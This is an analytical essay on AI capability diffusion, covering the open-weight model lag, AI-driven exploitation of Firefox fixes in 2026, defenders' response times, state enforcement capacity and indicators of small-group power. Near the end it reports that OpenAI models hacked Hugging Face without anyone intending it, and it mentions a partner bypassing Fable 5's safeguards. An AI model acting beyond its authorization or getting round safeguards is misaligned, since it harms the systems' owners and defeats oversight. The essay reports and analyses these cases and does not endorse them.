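Defenders can need a buffer even if they always have better AI than attackers, because a better model can't help a hospital that has no staff to install the repairs it produces. Some people object that better AI would be enough without a buffer, and Toner thinks this will be true in some cases.

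### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually estimate the diffusion lag from the age of the closed models that the best open-weight model can match. Open weights are a good measure because a developer can't monitor or ban someone who has downloaded them. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can reverse a release.

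*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability since January 2026, up from three in October 2025. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

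| Measurement in 2026 | What the models did | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Many kinds of task | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity tasks | 6–7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | Single cybersecurity problems | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | Attacks on a network, in many steps | Just under 7 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public questions | Many kinds of task | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private questions | Many kinds of task | 8–10 months |

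The difference between results on public and private questions probably arises because developers train their models on material that resembles the public tests, or fail to remove the tests from the training data. The result on private questions is therefore a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. Long tasks also widen the gap, perhaps because open models lose track of a plan sooner.

Test setups also affect measured capability. The newsletter Interconnects points out that Epoch's index tests coding with very simple software, while developers train their models to work inside more elaborate tools. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so its results may slightly understate what they can do.

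All these figures leave out models that developers have finished but not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model and the release of Fable 5. If a developer has a closed model for 114 days before releasing it, and open models match it four months after release, the developer's staff are nearly eight months ahead of a small group relying on open models. Outside defenders benefit from the time before release only if the developer gives them early access or warns them.

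Researchers disagree about the trend. AISI found that the cybersecurity lag, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since shrunk, while Edwards and Emberson found that the general lag had grown slightly. Cloutier and colleagues suggest an explanation: the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others then work out how it did so. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match the first model that worked reliably as an agent. This decline is fast, but it is based on very few cases.

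A small group also needs to afford the model and the hardware. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. These prices are for models running on a company's servers. Groups that want to run a model on a consumer graphics card have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag for models that small at up to a year.

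### Computer security from April to December 2026

Computer security has the best evidence on the response lag, because software makers date their repairs and researchers test them. The main events of 2026 were these:

- April 7: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability, and a project to give selected defenders early access.
- May: Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) described how the maker of the Firefox browser was using the model to find and fix flaws.
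- August 14: Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
- About August 28: Z.ai released the weights after vetted security firms had tried the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.
- September 22: Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not yet risen comparably.
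- October 30: Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit published Firefox fixes before users received them.
- November 24: Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.
- December 1: AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

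In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats GLM-5.3 as the first open model to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability. If that is right, the capability took 143 days to spread to an open model, and Z.ai's two-week delay accounted for about a tenth of that time.

The Firefox result shows how cheap an attack can become after a model's weights are public. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing each. That figure excludes the cost of preparing the experiment. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 per version. Epoch spent about as much attacking Google's Chrome browser and failed.

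Anthropic had already shown that Mythos Preview could do similar work, succeeding on 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted successes per fix and Epoch counted them per version. Epoch's attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw.

### Was the buffer long enough?

In April, some commentators predicted a disaster if malicious people got hold of Mythos Preview. A few weeks before the Firefox result, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April. After many serious flaws came to light in what some people called "Black October", Lambert was less confident but largely kept to this view. He expects AI to speed up familiar security problems and force the software industry to make expensive changes.

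Events so far fit Lambert's prediction about GLM-5.3 fairly well, but they are weak evidence about what would have happened after an open release in April. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Mozilla and others had spent almost five months repairing software using closed models. If those repairs prevented serious attacks, an April release would have been worse.

According to the NCSC, the AI-driven attacks it had seen exploited familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks are easy to detect for now because the software makes so many attempts.

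Illegal resale can shorten the diffusion lag, because someone who buys access to a closed model from a criminal doesn't have to wait for an open one. However, the developer may notice and cut them off.

### How long defenders take

The response lag varies enormously between organizations. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, but Epoch's attacks took less than two days. If developers publish fixes at random times, the average exposure before the next update is

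exposure = (T − a)² / 2T

where T is the time between updates and a is the time an attacker needs. With a two-day attack, updates every four weeks leave users exposed for about 12 days on average, weekly updates leave them exposed for about 1.8 days, and updates every two days remove the exposure. Users who delay installing an update remain exposed for longer. Developers can also keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it, as Ament and colleagues suggest.

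Other organizations take years to respond. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI can now find in minutes. For an organization with such a key, the delay began long before Mythos Preview existed. In late November, 231 days after Anthropic's announcement, attackers were still finding many such old mistakes.

Open AI models help some defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. But it also cites the argument that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, while a hospital's agent could lock doctors out of patient records. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, therefore expects AI to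 favor attackers until automated defenses are reliable enough to trust.

### Whether windows close, recur or become permanent

Even if defenders adapt to one advance, the next can leave them exposed again. Suppose each advance takes six months to reach small groups, but institutions need eight months of work to adapt to it. The institutions start promptly but can work on only one advance at a time.

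| Time between advances | First window | Second window | Third window | Fifth window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 8 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 6 months | 10 months | 18 months |

Institutions finish adapting to each advance before the next appears if advances are at least eight months apart. If advances come every six months, institutions fall two months further behind each time, and from the eighteenth month on, small groups always have at least one open window to exploit, even though each window eventually closes.

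The pace in 2026 was close to the dangerous range. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GPT-6 Astra was in use by October, so two large jumps in hacking ability came at most about six months apart. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together now release a model every 51 days on average, though few releases create a new threat. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability around February to May 2027. AISI warns that its past measurements don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells organizations to reconsider their risks now.

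The example understates the value of repairs that work against many models. Deleting an unused key stops every future AI from finding it, and automatic updates help against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The NCSC's evidence suggests that most victims needed this kind of basic work. Institutions can also respond with blunt measures without understanding each new model. Ladybird, for example, stopped accepting code from outsiders about a year after poor AI contributions began to rise.

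Security flaws may also run out. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually win if they can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) asks how long a project would have to do nothing but fix flaws before AI stopped finding them so quickly. Nobody knows, and the answer probably differs between a small program and a browser. Opportunities for fraud against people don't run out in the same way, because each new customer can fall for an old trick.

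Toner thinks preparation could fail if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The improvement in hacking would then spread with almost no delay.

Outside computer security, responses can be so slow that a longer diffusion lag makes little difference. Closing e-gold took about eight years. If a response takes eight years and the diffusion lag is six months, small groups have seven and a half years to use the capability before the response arrives. Doubling the diffusion lag would still leave them seven. A regulator this slow would gain far more by acting faster than by delaying an open model.

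### Whether gains last after a window closes

Some gains last because they no longer depend on the advantage that produced them. Preseen's founder can keep the $2 million his AI reportedly won on Kalshi even if rivals stop it from winning more. New rules can also protect people who acted before the rules took effect. Godot's permission rule, for example, doesn't affect someone who had already used AI to make four useful contributions.

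Customers are harder to keep. If a group kept 30 percent of its customers each month, about the rate for the top tenth of solo companies in Stripe's data, 1,000 customers won during the delay would shrink to about 27 after three months. At a typical company's rate, practically none would remain. A group whose only advantage was reaching the market first would have to offer something customers couldn't soon get elsewhere, and large companies have more money to spend on winning those customers over.

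Gains that depend on deception are less secure because institutions can recheck old cases. Britain's identity checks apply to existing company directors as well as new ones, so someone who registered an invented director in 2020 benefited for only a few years.

Damage can remain after the response arrives. An update repairs the flaw that let an intruder in, but it doesn't return stolen medical records or cancel passwords the intruder copied. A delay of two days may therefore be enough for a group that wants to steal or destroy, while a group that wants to build a business may need one that lasts for years.

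## Whether governments have the will and the means to tighten controls

Many of the delays that small groups can exploit end only if a government decides to end them. To tighten a rule permanently, a government has to want the change, be able to enforce it, and keep it in force despite opposition from people who gain from looser rules. It can fail at any one of these. For example, the United States spent about four years creating a register of company owners and then exempted nearly every company from it.

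In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes infrastructural power, the ability to carry out decisions across a whole society, from despotic power, the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with anyone. A Roman emperor could order almost anything but had trouble enforcing his orders on people far away. A modern democracy can't execute its critics, but it can tax income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

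Mann adds that democracies have a lot of power over individuals and weaker groups but little over dominant ones. If that is still true, a government should find it easier to restrain five people than a large AI company.

### Whether AI will overwhelm the state

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond thinks governments will fall behind. His essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) begins by imagining that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls. People could give up on privacy, line their houses with lead, or create an authority powerful enough to inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond expects AI to force similar choices.

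Hammond argues that AI will weaken the state because private organizations adopt it faster and face fewer legal limits on using it. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the American constitution would still protect a suspect from having to incriminate himself, but an employer could secretly record a worker's face and run the test. In his scenario for 2032 to 2035, three people can build a company worth billions, AI accountants make tax returns so complicated that the authorities audit ever fewer of them, and lawsuits written by AI overwhelm the courts. Private firms then take over much of the state's work. Hammond sees a small precedent in New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to 10 percent in five years as ride-hailing apps replaced them.

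States can use AI too, and some of Hammond's own evidence suggests that they would benefit. He cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American government between 1817 and 1905. As railroads and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew. Mann makes the related point that states and private groups both used writing, coinage and fast communication, so these techniques alone didn't decide which side gained. Hammond has since taken a more balanced view, warning with Bullock and Krier in *AGI, governments, and free societies* (2025) that AI could produce either an overbearing state or one that has lost its authority to private groups.

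It is too early to test most of Hammond's scenario, but parts of it have happened earlier than he assumed, both in what small groups can do and in how governments control AI. Medvi had $401 million in sales in 2025 with two employees. Hammond assumed that Washington would have begun to regulate the leading AI companies by 2028 to 2031, but Washington had already forced one of them to withdraw two models in June 2026.

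### What governments have gained from automation

France has shown how AI can make small offenses worth pursuing. In a trial in nine regions, its tax office used software to search aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools. By August 2022 it had found about 20,000 and expected some €10 million in extra tax, or roughly €500 per pool, which few tax offices would pay an inspector to look for. Small groups that rely on being too minor to notice can therefore expect less protection, at least when their activities leave a trace that software can find.

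The US Treasury reported a larger gain, saying that better use of data had helped it prevent or recover more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments in the 2024 fiscal year, up from about $650 million the year before. It attributed $1 billion of this to using machine learning to find check fraud. But federal agencies estimated that they made $162 billion in improper payments that year, so the $4 billion was equivalent to only about 2.5 percent of that amount.

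Governments rely on banks to do much of the work of detecting money laundering. HSBC said in 2023 that a Google system found two to four times as much suspicious activity as the bank's old software while raising 60 percent fewer alerts. Both companies had reasons to publicize a success, and the figures don't show how many launderers police caught as a result.

Automation can also do great damage when an agency trusts it too much. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year and demanded repayment when the result didn't match what they had reported, so people with irregular work appeared to have cheated. The government unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and later had to refund hundreds of millions of dollars. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but an unchecked AI system could make the same sort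 of mistake.

Better detection also helps only as far as people can act on it. Suppose an agency has 100 investigators who can each handle 20 cases a year, and a fifth of those cases turn out to be fraud. The agency catches 400 frauds. If AI helps it choose cases so that three fifths are fraud, it catches 1,200. But if criminals use AI to commit three times as many frauds, the agency catches the same share as before. To stop a larger share, it would need more investigators or a way to prevent fraud without investigating it, such as having banks check Social Security numbers before opening accounts.

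### Staff, budgets and results

The collapse in tax audits that Hammond describes began long before modern AI. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 0.9 percent of individual returns for 2010 and 0.25 percent for 2019, mainly because it had lost money and staff. In 2022 Congress gave it nearly $80 billion in extra funding over ten years, then took back about half. Its workforce fell from roughly 102,000 people to 76,000 in the first half of 2025. A falling audit rate is poor evidence that AI is overwhelming the state, since legislators can cause one by cutting the agency's budget.

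Tax enforcement can more than pay for itself. The economists William Boning, Nathaniel Hendren and their colleagues estimated in 2023 that each extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of American earners brings in more than $12. When a government turns down this return, its tax agency is short of staff because the government lacks the will to fund them.

FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, has about 300 employees. In the 2023 fiscal year it received 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity, or about 60 per employee per working day. Other agencies also search these reports, so FinCEN doesn't have to read them all, but with so many per employee it depends on software and on the banks' own judgment.

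The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, provides the best international comparison of results. Its assessors judge separately whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work. In 2022 it reported that 52 percent of 120 jurisdictions had the laws and structures needed to identify companies' real owners, but only 9 percent identified them effectively. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for effectiveness in this area.

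A good rating doesn't prove that a country has closed the gap. FATF rated Britain's work on company ownership as substantially effective in 2018, seven years before Britain began checking directors' identities. The ratings are also slow to reflect changes because years pass between full assessments.

### Bostrom's case for much stronger policing

States can tolerate many failures to prevent ordinary crime. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where they couldn't, because anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning those materials would be nearly impossible, and the threat of punishment would not deter the few people willing to destroy a city whatever happened to them.

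Bostrom hypothesizes that some future level of technology will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better governed. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. If the danger came from individuals or small groups, states would need to prevent practically every attempt.

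Police would have to stop nearly all would-be attackers. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an attack. Even at one in a million, the United States would have about 340 such people. To hold the chance of even one successful attack to, say, one in ten, police would have to stop about 99.97 percent of them.

Bostrom describes one way to tighten controls, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output.

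Civil libertarians object that a system able to stop every attack could also stop every protest. Whoever controlled it could watch judges, journalists and opposition politicians, and a few insiders might use it to seize power. Bostrom's version includes close supervision of the officers, but their supervisors would need supervision too. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor. He also regards the hypothesis as an open question.

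False alarms would be another serious problem. If the AI wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 340,000 Americans, or a thousand for each real attacker. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of several cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Keeping to even that ratio would require a false alarm rate of one in ten thousand.

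The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), warns against relying too heavily on governance. Some dangers may also have narrower remedies. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody would need a machine at home, which would be far less intrusive than watching everyone. His argument also gives no reason to watch everyone to prevent fraud or unlicensed business, because a society can survive these.

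### Four recent tests

Recent decisions in three jurisdictions suggest that will is often the scarcer condition.

| Measure | Will | Means | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US register of company owners | Strong in Congress in 2021, weak in the administration from 2025 | A working database and millions of reports | Nearly all companies exempt since March 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Strong in 2024, weaker since | Technical standards not ready | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
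| US controls on two Anthropic models | Reversed within weeks | One letter to one company | Models withdrawn in hours, back after 19 days |
| China's online identity system | Strong | Existing checks on names and phones | In force since July 2025, officially voluntary |

Congress passed the ownership law over President Trump's veto in January 2021. It required companies to tell FinCEN which people really owned or controlled them. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes how lawsuits interrupted the rule in late 2024 and early 2025. The rule had been back in force for less than two weeks when the Treasury announced it would not enforce the rule against American companies.

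In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury made permanent the exemption of U.S. companies from beneficial ownership reporting, calling it a victory for small businesses (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, reports that the number of companies covered fell from about 32.5 million to 28,000, all foreign. FinCEN plans to delete data from about 15 million reports by February 2027, so a later government would have to collect the information again to restore the register.

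The courts did not force this outcome, since a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that Congress had the power to pass the law. Twenty-one states sued in October 2026 to restore the rule and stop the deletion, so the reversal may not be final. Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026) reports that the OECD asked for better information in June, but foreign pressure has had little visible effect.

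The register's value to police is harder to judge. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) warns that the exemption may prolong the risks from shell companies, because state records often don't show the real owner. The Treasury rejected GAO's recommendation to look for ways to fill the gap. But GAO found that searches by the six agencies in the pilot program fell sharply in October 2024, months before the exemption. Banks must still ask new company customers who owns them.

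The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on AI used for hiring, lending and other sensitive decisions. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards were late. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, note that governments were also loosening AI rules to compete with other countries, while companies warned that compliance costs would drive development elsewhere. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, so European legislators were evidently still willing to restrict a use of AI when the harm was easy to see.

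### One letter to Anthropic

American policy toward AI models changed direction several times in a few weeks. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump delayed an order on voluntary reporting, then signed a weaker version that ruled out mandatory licensing. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

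In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the department probably relied on a kind of letter that can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

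The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

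This case counts against Mann's claim that democracies are feeble toward dominant groups, since the government stopped Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, in an afternoon. That was possible because the company ran the models on servers it controlled. The same letter would not have stopped anyone from running an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

It is also unclear how long such power can last without settled rules. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's order on AI depends on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. An administration can abandon such a policy as quickly as it adopted it, and companies can't easily tell what would satisfy the government. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the government had finished its voluntary testing framework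 in August but had not published it. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it was uncertain even which models the framework covered.

### China's online identity system

Chinese law has long required online services to check users' real names, often through their phone numbers. Since July 2025, people have also been able to register with a government identity service and use the code it issues to sign in to websites and apps. Websites and apps receive less personal data this way, but the state may be able to link a person's accounts across many services.

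China's government says participation is voluntary, and about six million people, roughly one in 200 of the country's internet users, had enrolled by May 2025. This low figure understates the state's power, because most other users already had accounts tied to their names. The government also faces less organized opposition than a democracy would. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticized the plan in 2024, her post disappeared from the social network Weibo.

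China's example shows that a determined state can make anonymous accounts rare, but not that it can stop people from renting accounts to one another or running AI on their own computers.

### Which shocks change governments' minds

Bostrom expects strong measures to win support after "warning shots", disasters that make a danger obvious, but thinks the will to act may never appear without them. Hammond's account of the September 11 attacks supports the first claim. The United States quickly tightened airport security and expanded surveillance, and most of those measures outlasted the fear. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and cites an estimate that 1,600 more people died on the roads in the following year because people afraid to fly drove instead.

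A demonstration of danger can sometimes prompt governments to act without a disaster. The Center for American Progress traces the June 2026 order on AI to Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. In July, after OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Most bills never become law, though.

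Steady losses seem to affect policy much less than shocks do. In its 2026 risk assessment, the Treasury described shell companies that laundered money from drugs, cybercrime and fraud, but a few months later it made the ownership exemption permanent. If this pattern holds, one spectacular incident will do more to tighten controls than thousands of small frauds. These are only a few cases, though, and people are more likely to remember shocks that changed policy.

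### Who would bear the cost

The ownership law was aimed largely at small companies. It exempted 23 kinds of organization, including banks and companies with more than 20 full-time American employees and more than $5 million in revenue, because most were already known to regulators. FinCEN estimated that filing the first report would cost a simple company about $85. This burden was modest, but it fell on tens of millions of businesses whose owners vote. Small groups can therefore have political influence when they are numerous and respectable, which is an exception to Mann's rule about weaker groups.

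Controls on AI models first affect the companies that make them, but they may affect customers who lose access for longer. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the remaining controls. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had previously done. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. Under either system, a large bank is more likely to be on the list than a five-person company unknown to officials in Washington.

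Stricter duties on banks could have a similar effect. If checking a new business costs a bank $300 a year and the account earns the bank $200, the bank will lose money even if the business is honest. A large company's account might earn thousands, so the same check would hardly matter. Governments can protect small firms by exempting them from a rule, but this gives dishonest groups good reason to stay small enough to qualify.

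## Indicators that would show small groups gaining ground

It will take years to learn whether governments, banks and rivals can hold back small groups that use AI. Until then, some published figures and events can indicate whether these groups are gaining ground, while others attract attention but aren't evidence either way.

### How much one event should change a forecast

An event supports a forecast only if it is likelier when the forecast is true than when it is false. The rule for updating is

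new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the forecast is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that small groups will gain the power of large organizations, which is odds of 30 to 70. Then something happens that is three times as likely if small groups will gain that power as if they won't. The odds become 90 to 70, which is a probability of about 56 percent.

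If the event doesn't happen, the reader should think it less likely that small groups will gain this power. Suppose the event had a 60 percent chance of happening by 2028 if they were going to gain it, and a 20 percent chance otherwise. A reader who had put the chance of their gaining it at 30 percent should lower that to about 18 percent if 2028 passes without the event.

Another event of the same strength would raise the 56 percent to 79 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. If one new AI model improves the results of two robot contests, those results are evidence of a single advance.

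### Four questions that divide the forecasts

A crux is a question whose answer would change somebody's mind about a larger one. The disagreement about small groups has four main cruxes:

- Is physical work limited by what machines can do, or by the consent of landlords, insurers and inspectors?
- Do gates tighten faster than evasion improves?
- Do incumbents gain more from AI than small groups do?
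- Can companies registered in havens reach customers in rich countries?

Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge tests how well robots do household chores. If a winner fully completed 90 percent of the chores by 2028, engineering would no longer be the main obstacle to automating simple physical jobs. Consent is harder to measure. The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), which lobbies for small American firms, asks owners every month to name their most important problem. If more of them named regulation or insurance than the cost or quality of labor, consent would probably have become the tighter limit. A recession could produce the same answers, though, because owners who are laying people off don't worry about hiring.

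For gates, one indicator is the share of attempted unauthorized fraud that succeeds, by value. UK Finance publishes this figure annually. If it exceeded 38 percent, its highest level since 2020, for two years in a row, that would suggest that evasion was improving faster than the gates. Fraud losses per account opened would be a better measure if banks published them. The time by which open-weight models lag closed ones also matters, because a lag of under two months would leave institutions almost no time to prepare.

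Nobody publishes regular statistics on what AI-run companies in havens sell abroad, so the best evidence will come from changes in rules. If the United States or the European Union let banks serve AI-run companies without identifying a person in control, such a company could open an account in a rich market. It would be a sign of the opposite if FATF added a haven to its list of countries with weak money-laundering controls because it registers companies that nobody controls. Other havens would then have good reason to require a person in control. FATF updates the list three times a year, and the Cayman Islands, which was on it from 2021 to 2023, had to make reforms to get off.

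### Market share of the largest firms

If small groups are taking business from large organizations, the largest firms' share of sales should eventually fall. It rose for most of the past century. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) covers ten rich economies. NBER's summary, *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), reports that in most countries with data, the top 1 percent of firms made around 50 percent of sales in the 1950s and 1960s and 70 to 80 percent by the 2010s. The share of workers at the largest employers stayed near half.

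Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms replaced more of their workers with machines because they were more willing to pay for automation. AI may not give incumbents the same advantage, because a small firm can rent it by the month.

The top 1 percent's share of sales is also an awkward measure of whether small groups are gaining ground, because the top 1 percent includes more firms whenever the total number grows. Suppose the ten largest firms in an economy of 1,000 make 70 percent of sales and the next ten make 10 percent. If 1,000 people start tiny companies with almost no sales, the top 1 percent becomes 20 firms and its share jumps to 80 percent, although no large firm has sold anything more. A boom in solo businesses could therefore look like large firms gaining ground.

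Counting a fixed number of firms avoids this problem. The American Action Forum, a think tank, used the 2022 Economic Census to measure the share of sales made by the four largest firms in each American industry. It found that the proportions of industries with high, medium and low concentration had been fairly stable for 20 years. *Still Insignificant* (2025), published by ITIF, a think tank critical of aggressive antitrust policy, also finds little cause for concern. These results can be compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, because a company that ranks fifth in twenty industries can be very large without being among the top four in any of them.

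Both kinds of data arrive slowly. The series that Ma and colleagues used ends in 2020, and the Economic Census takes place every five years. ITIF published its analysis of the 2022 census in December 2025, so a similar analysis of the 2027 census may not appear until about 2030.

Poleg's *Winner-Take-Most Index* tracks each quarter how much of the profit reported to American securities regulators comes from the ten most profitable filers. Their share was growing as of the second quarter of 2026. Few small groups file such accounts, so a fall might only mean that the ten largest were losing to other big companies. But a continued rise would be surprising if small groups were gaining ground on a large scale.

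*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 AI experts ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe risks from AI over the next five years. This ranking is opinion, and centralization doesn't rule out small groups gaining power, since a few insiders who took over a government would be both a small group and an extreme case of centralization.

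### Revenue per employee

Revenue per employee seems to measure directly how much a few people can do with AI. Medvi had $401 million in sales and two employees, or about $200 million per employee. Its rival Hims & Hers had $2.4 billion in revenue and 2,442 employees, according to the blog Virtual Uncle, or just under $1 million per employee.

The comparison leaves out Medvi's contracted workers. Besides the doctors and pharmacists, they include contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies, as Buntz (2026) notes in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*. The number who work full time on Medvi's orders is unknown, but if it were about 400, Medvi's revenue per person would equal that of Hims & Hers. Even then, Medvi would make about three times as much profit per person, because it reported a profit margin of 16.2 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for Hims & Hers.

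Polsia, which sells AI that builds and runs companies, has similar gaps in its figures. Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, reports that it reached a revenue run rate of $4.5 million with its founder, Ben Broca, as the only employee. A run rate projects a short period's revenue over a full year, so it can overstate what a young company will earn if customers soon leave. Broca also relies on what he calls a "virtual team" at other firms, including lawyers. 李, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Broca lost money on many customers because of what he paid to use Claude, and later switched to free Chinese models. Revenue earned at a loss is evidence of investors' willingness to wait for profits more than of the founder's power.

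A better measure would subtract a company's payments to suppliers from its sales and divide the rest by the number of people who mainly work for it, whoever employs them. Nobody publishes this figure for small private companies, but audited accounts could provide a close estimate. A single company that sustained $100 million in annual sales for three years with fewer than 20 people, including contractors, could be a fluke, but ten would be strong evidence that small groups are gaining ground.

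### Bets on a one-person billion-dollar company

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2024 that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on when the first one-person company worth $1 billion would appear (Fortune, 2024). After the publicity about Medvi, he said he had won, according to Moneywise. But Medvi has two employees, and the $1.8 billion figure that drew attention was its projected sales for 2026, not a valuation.

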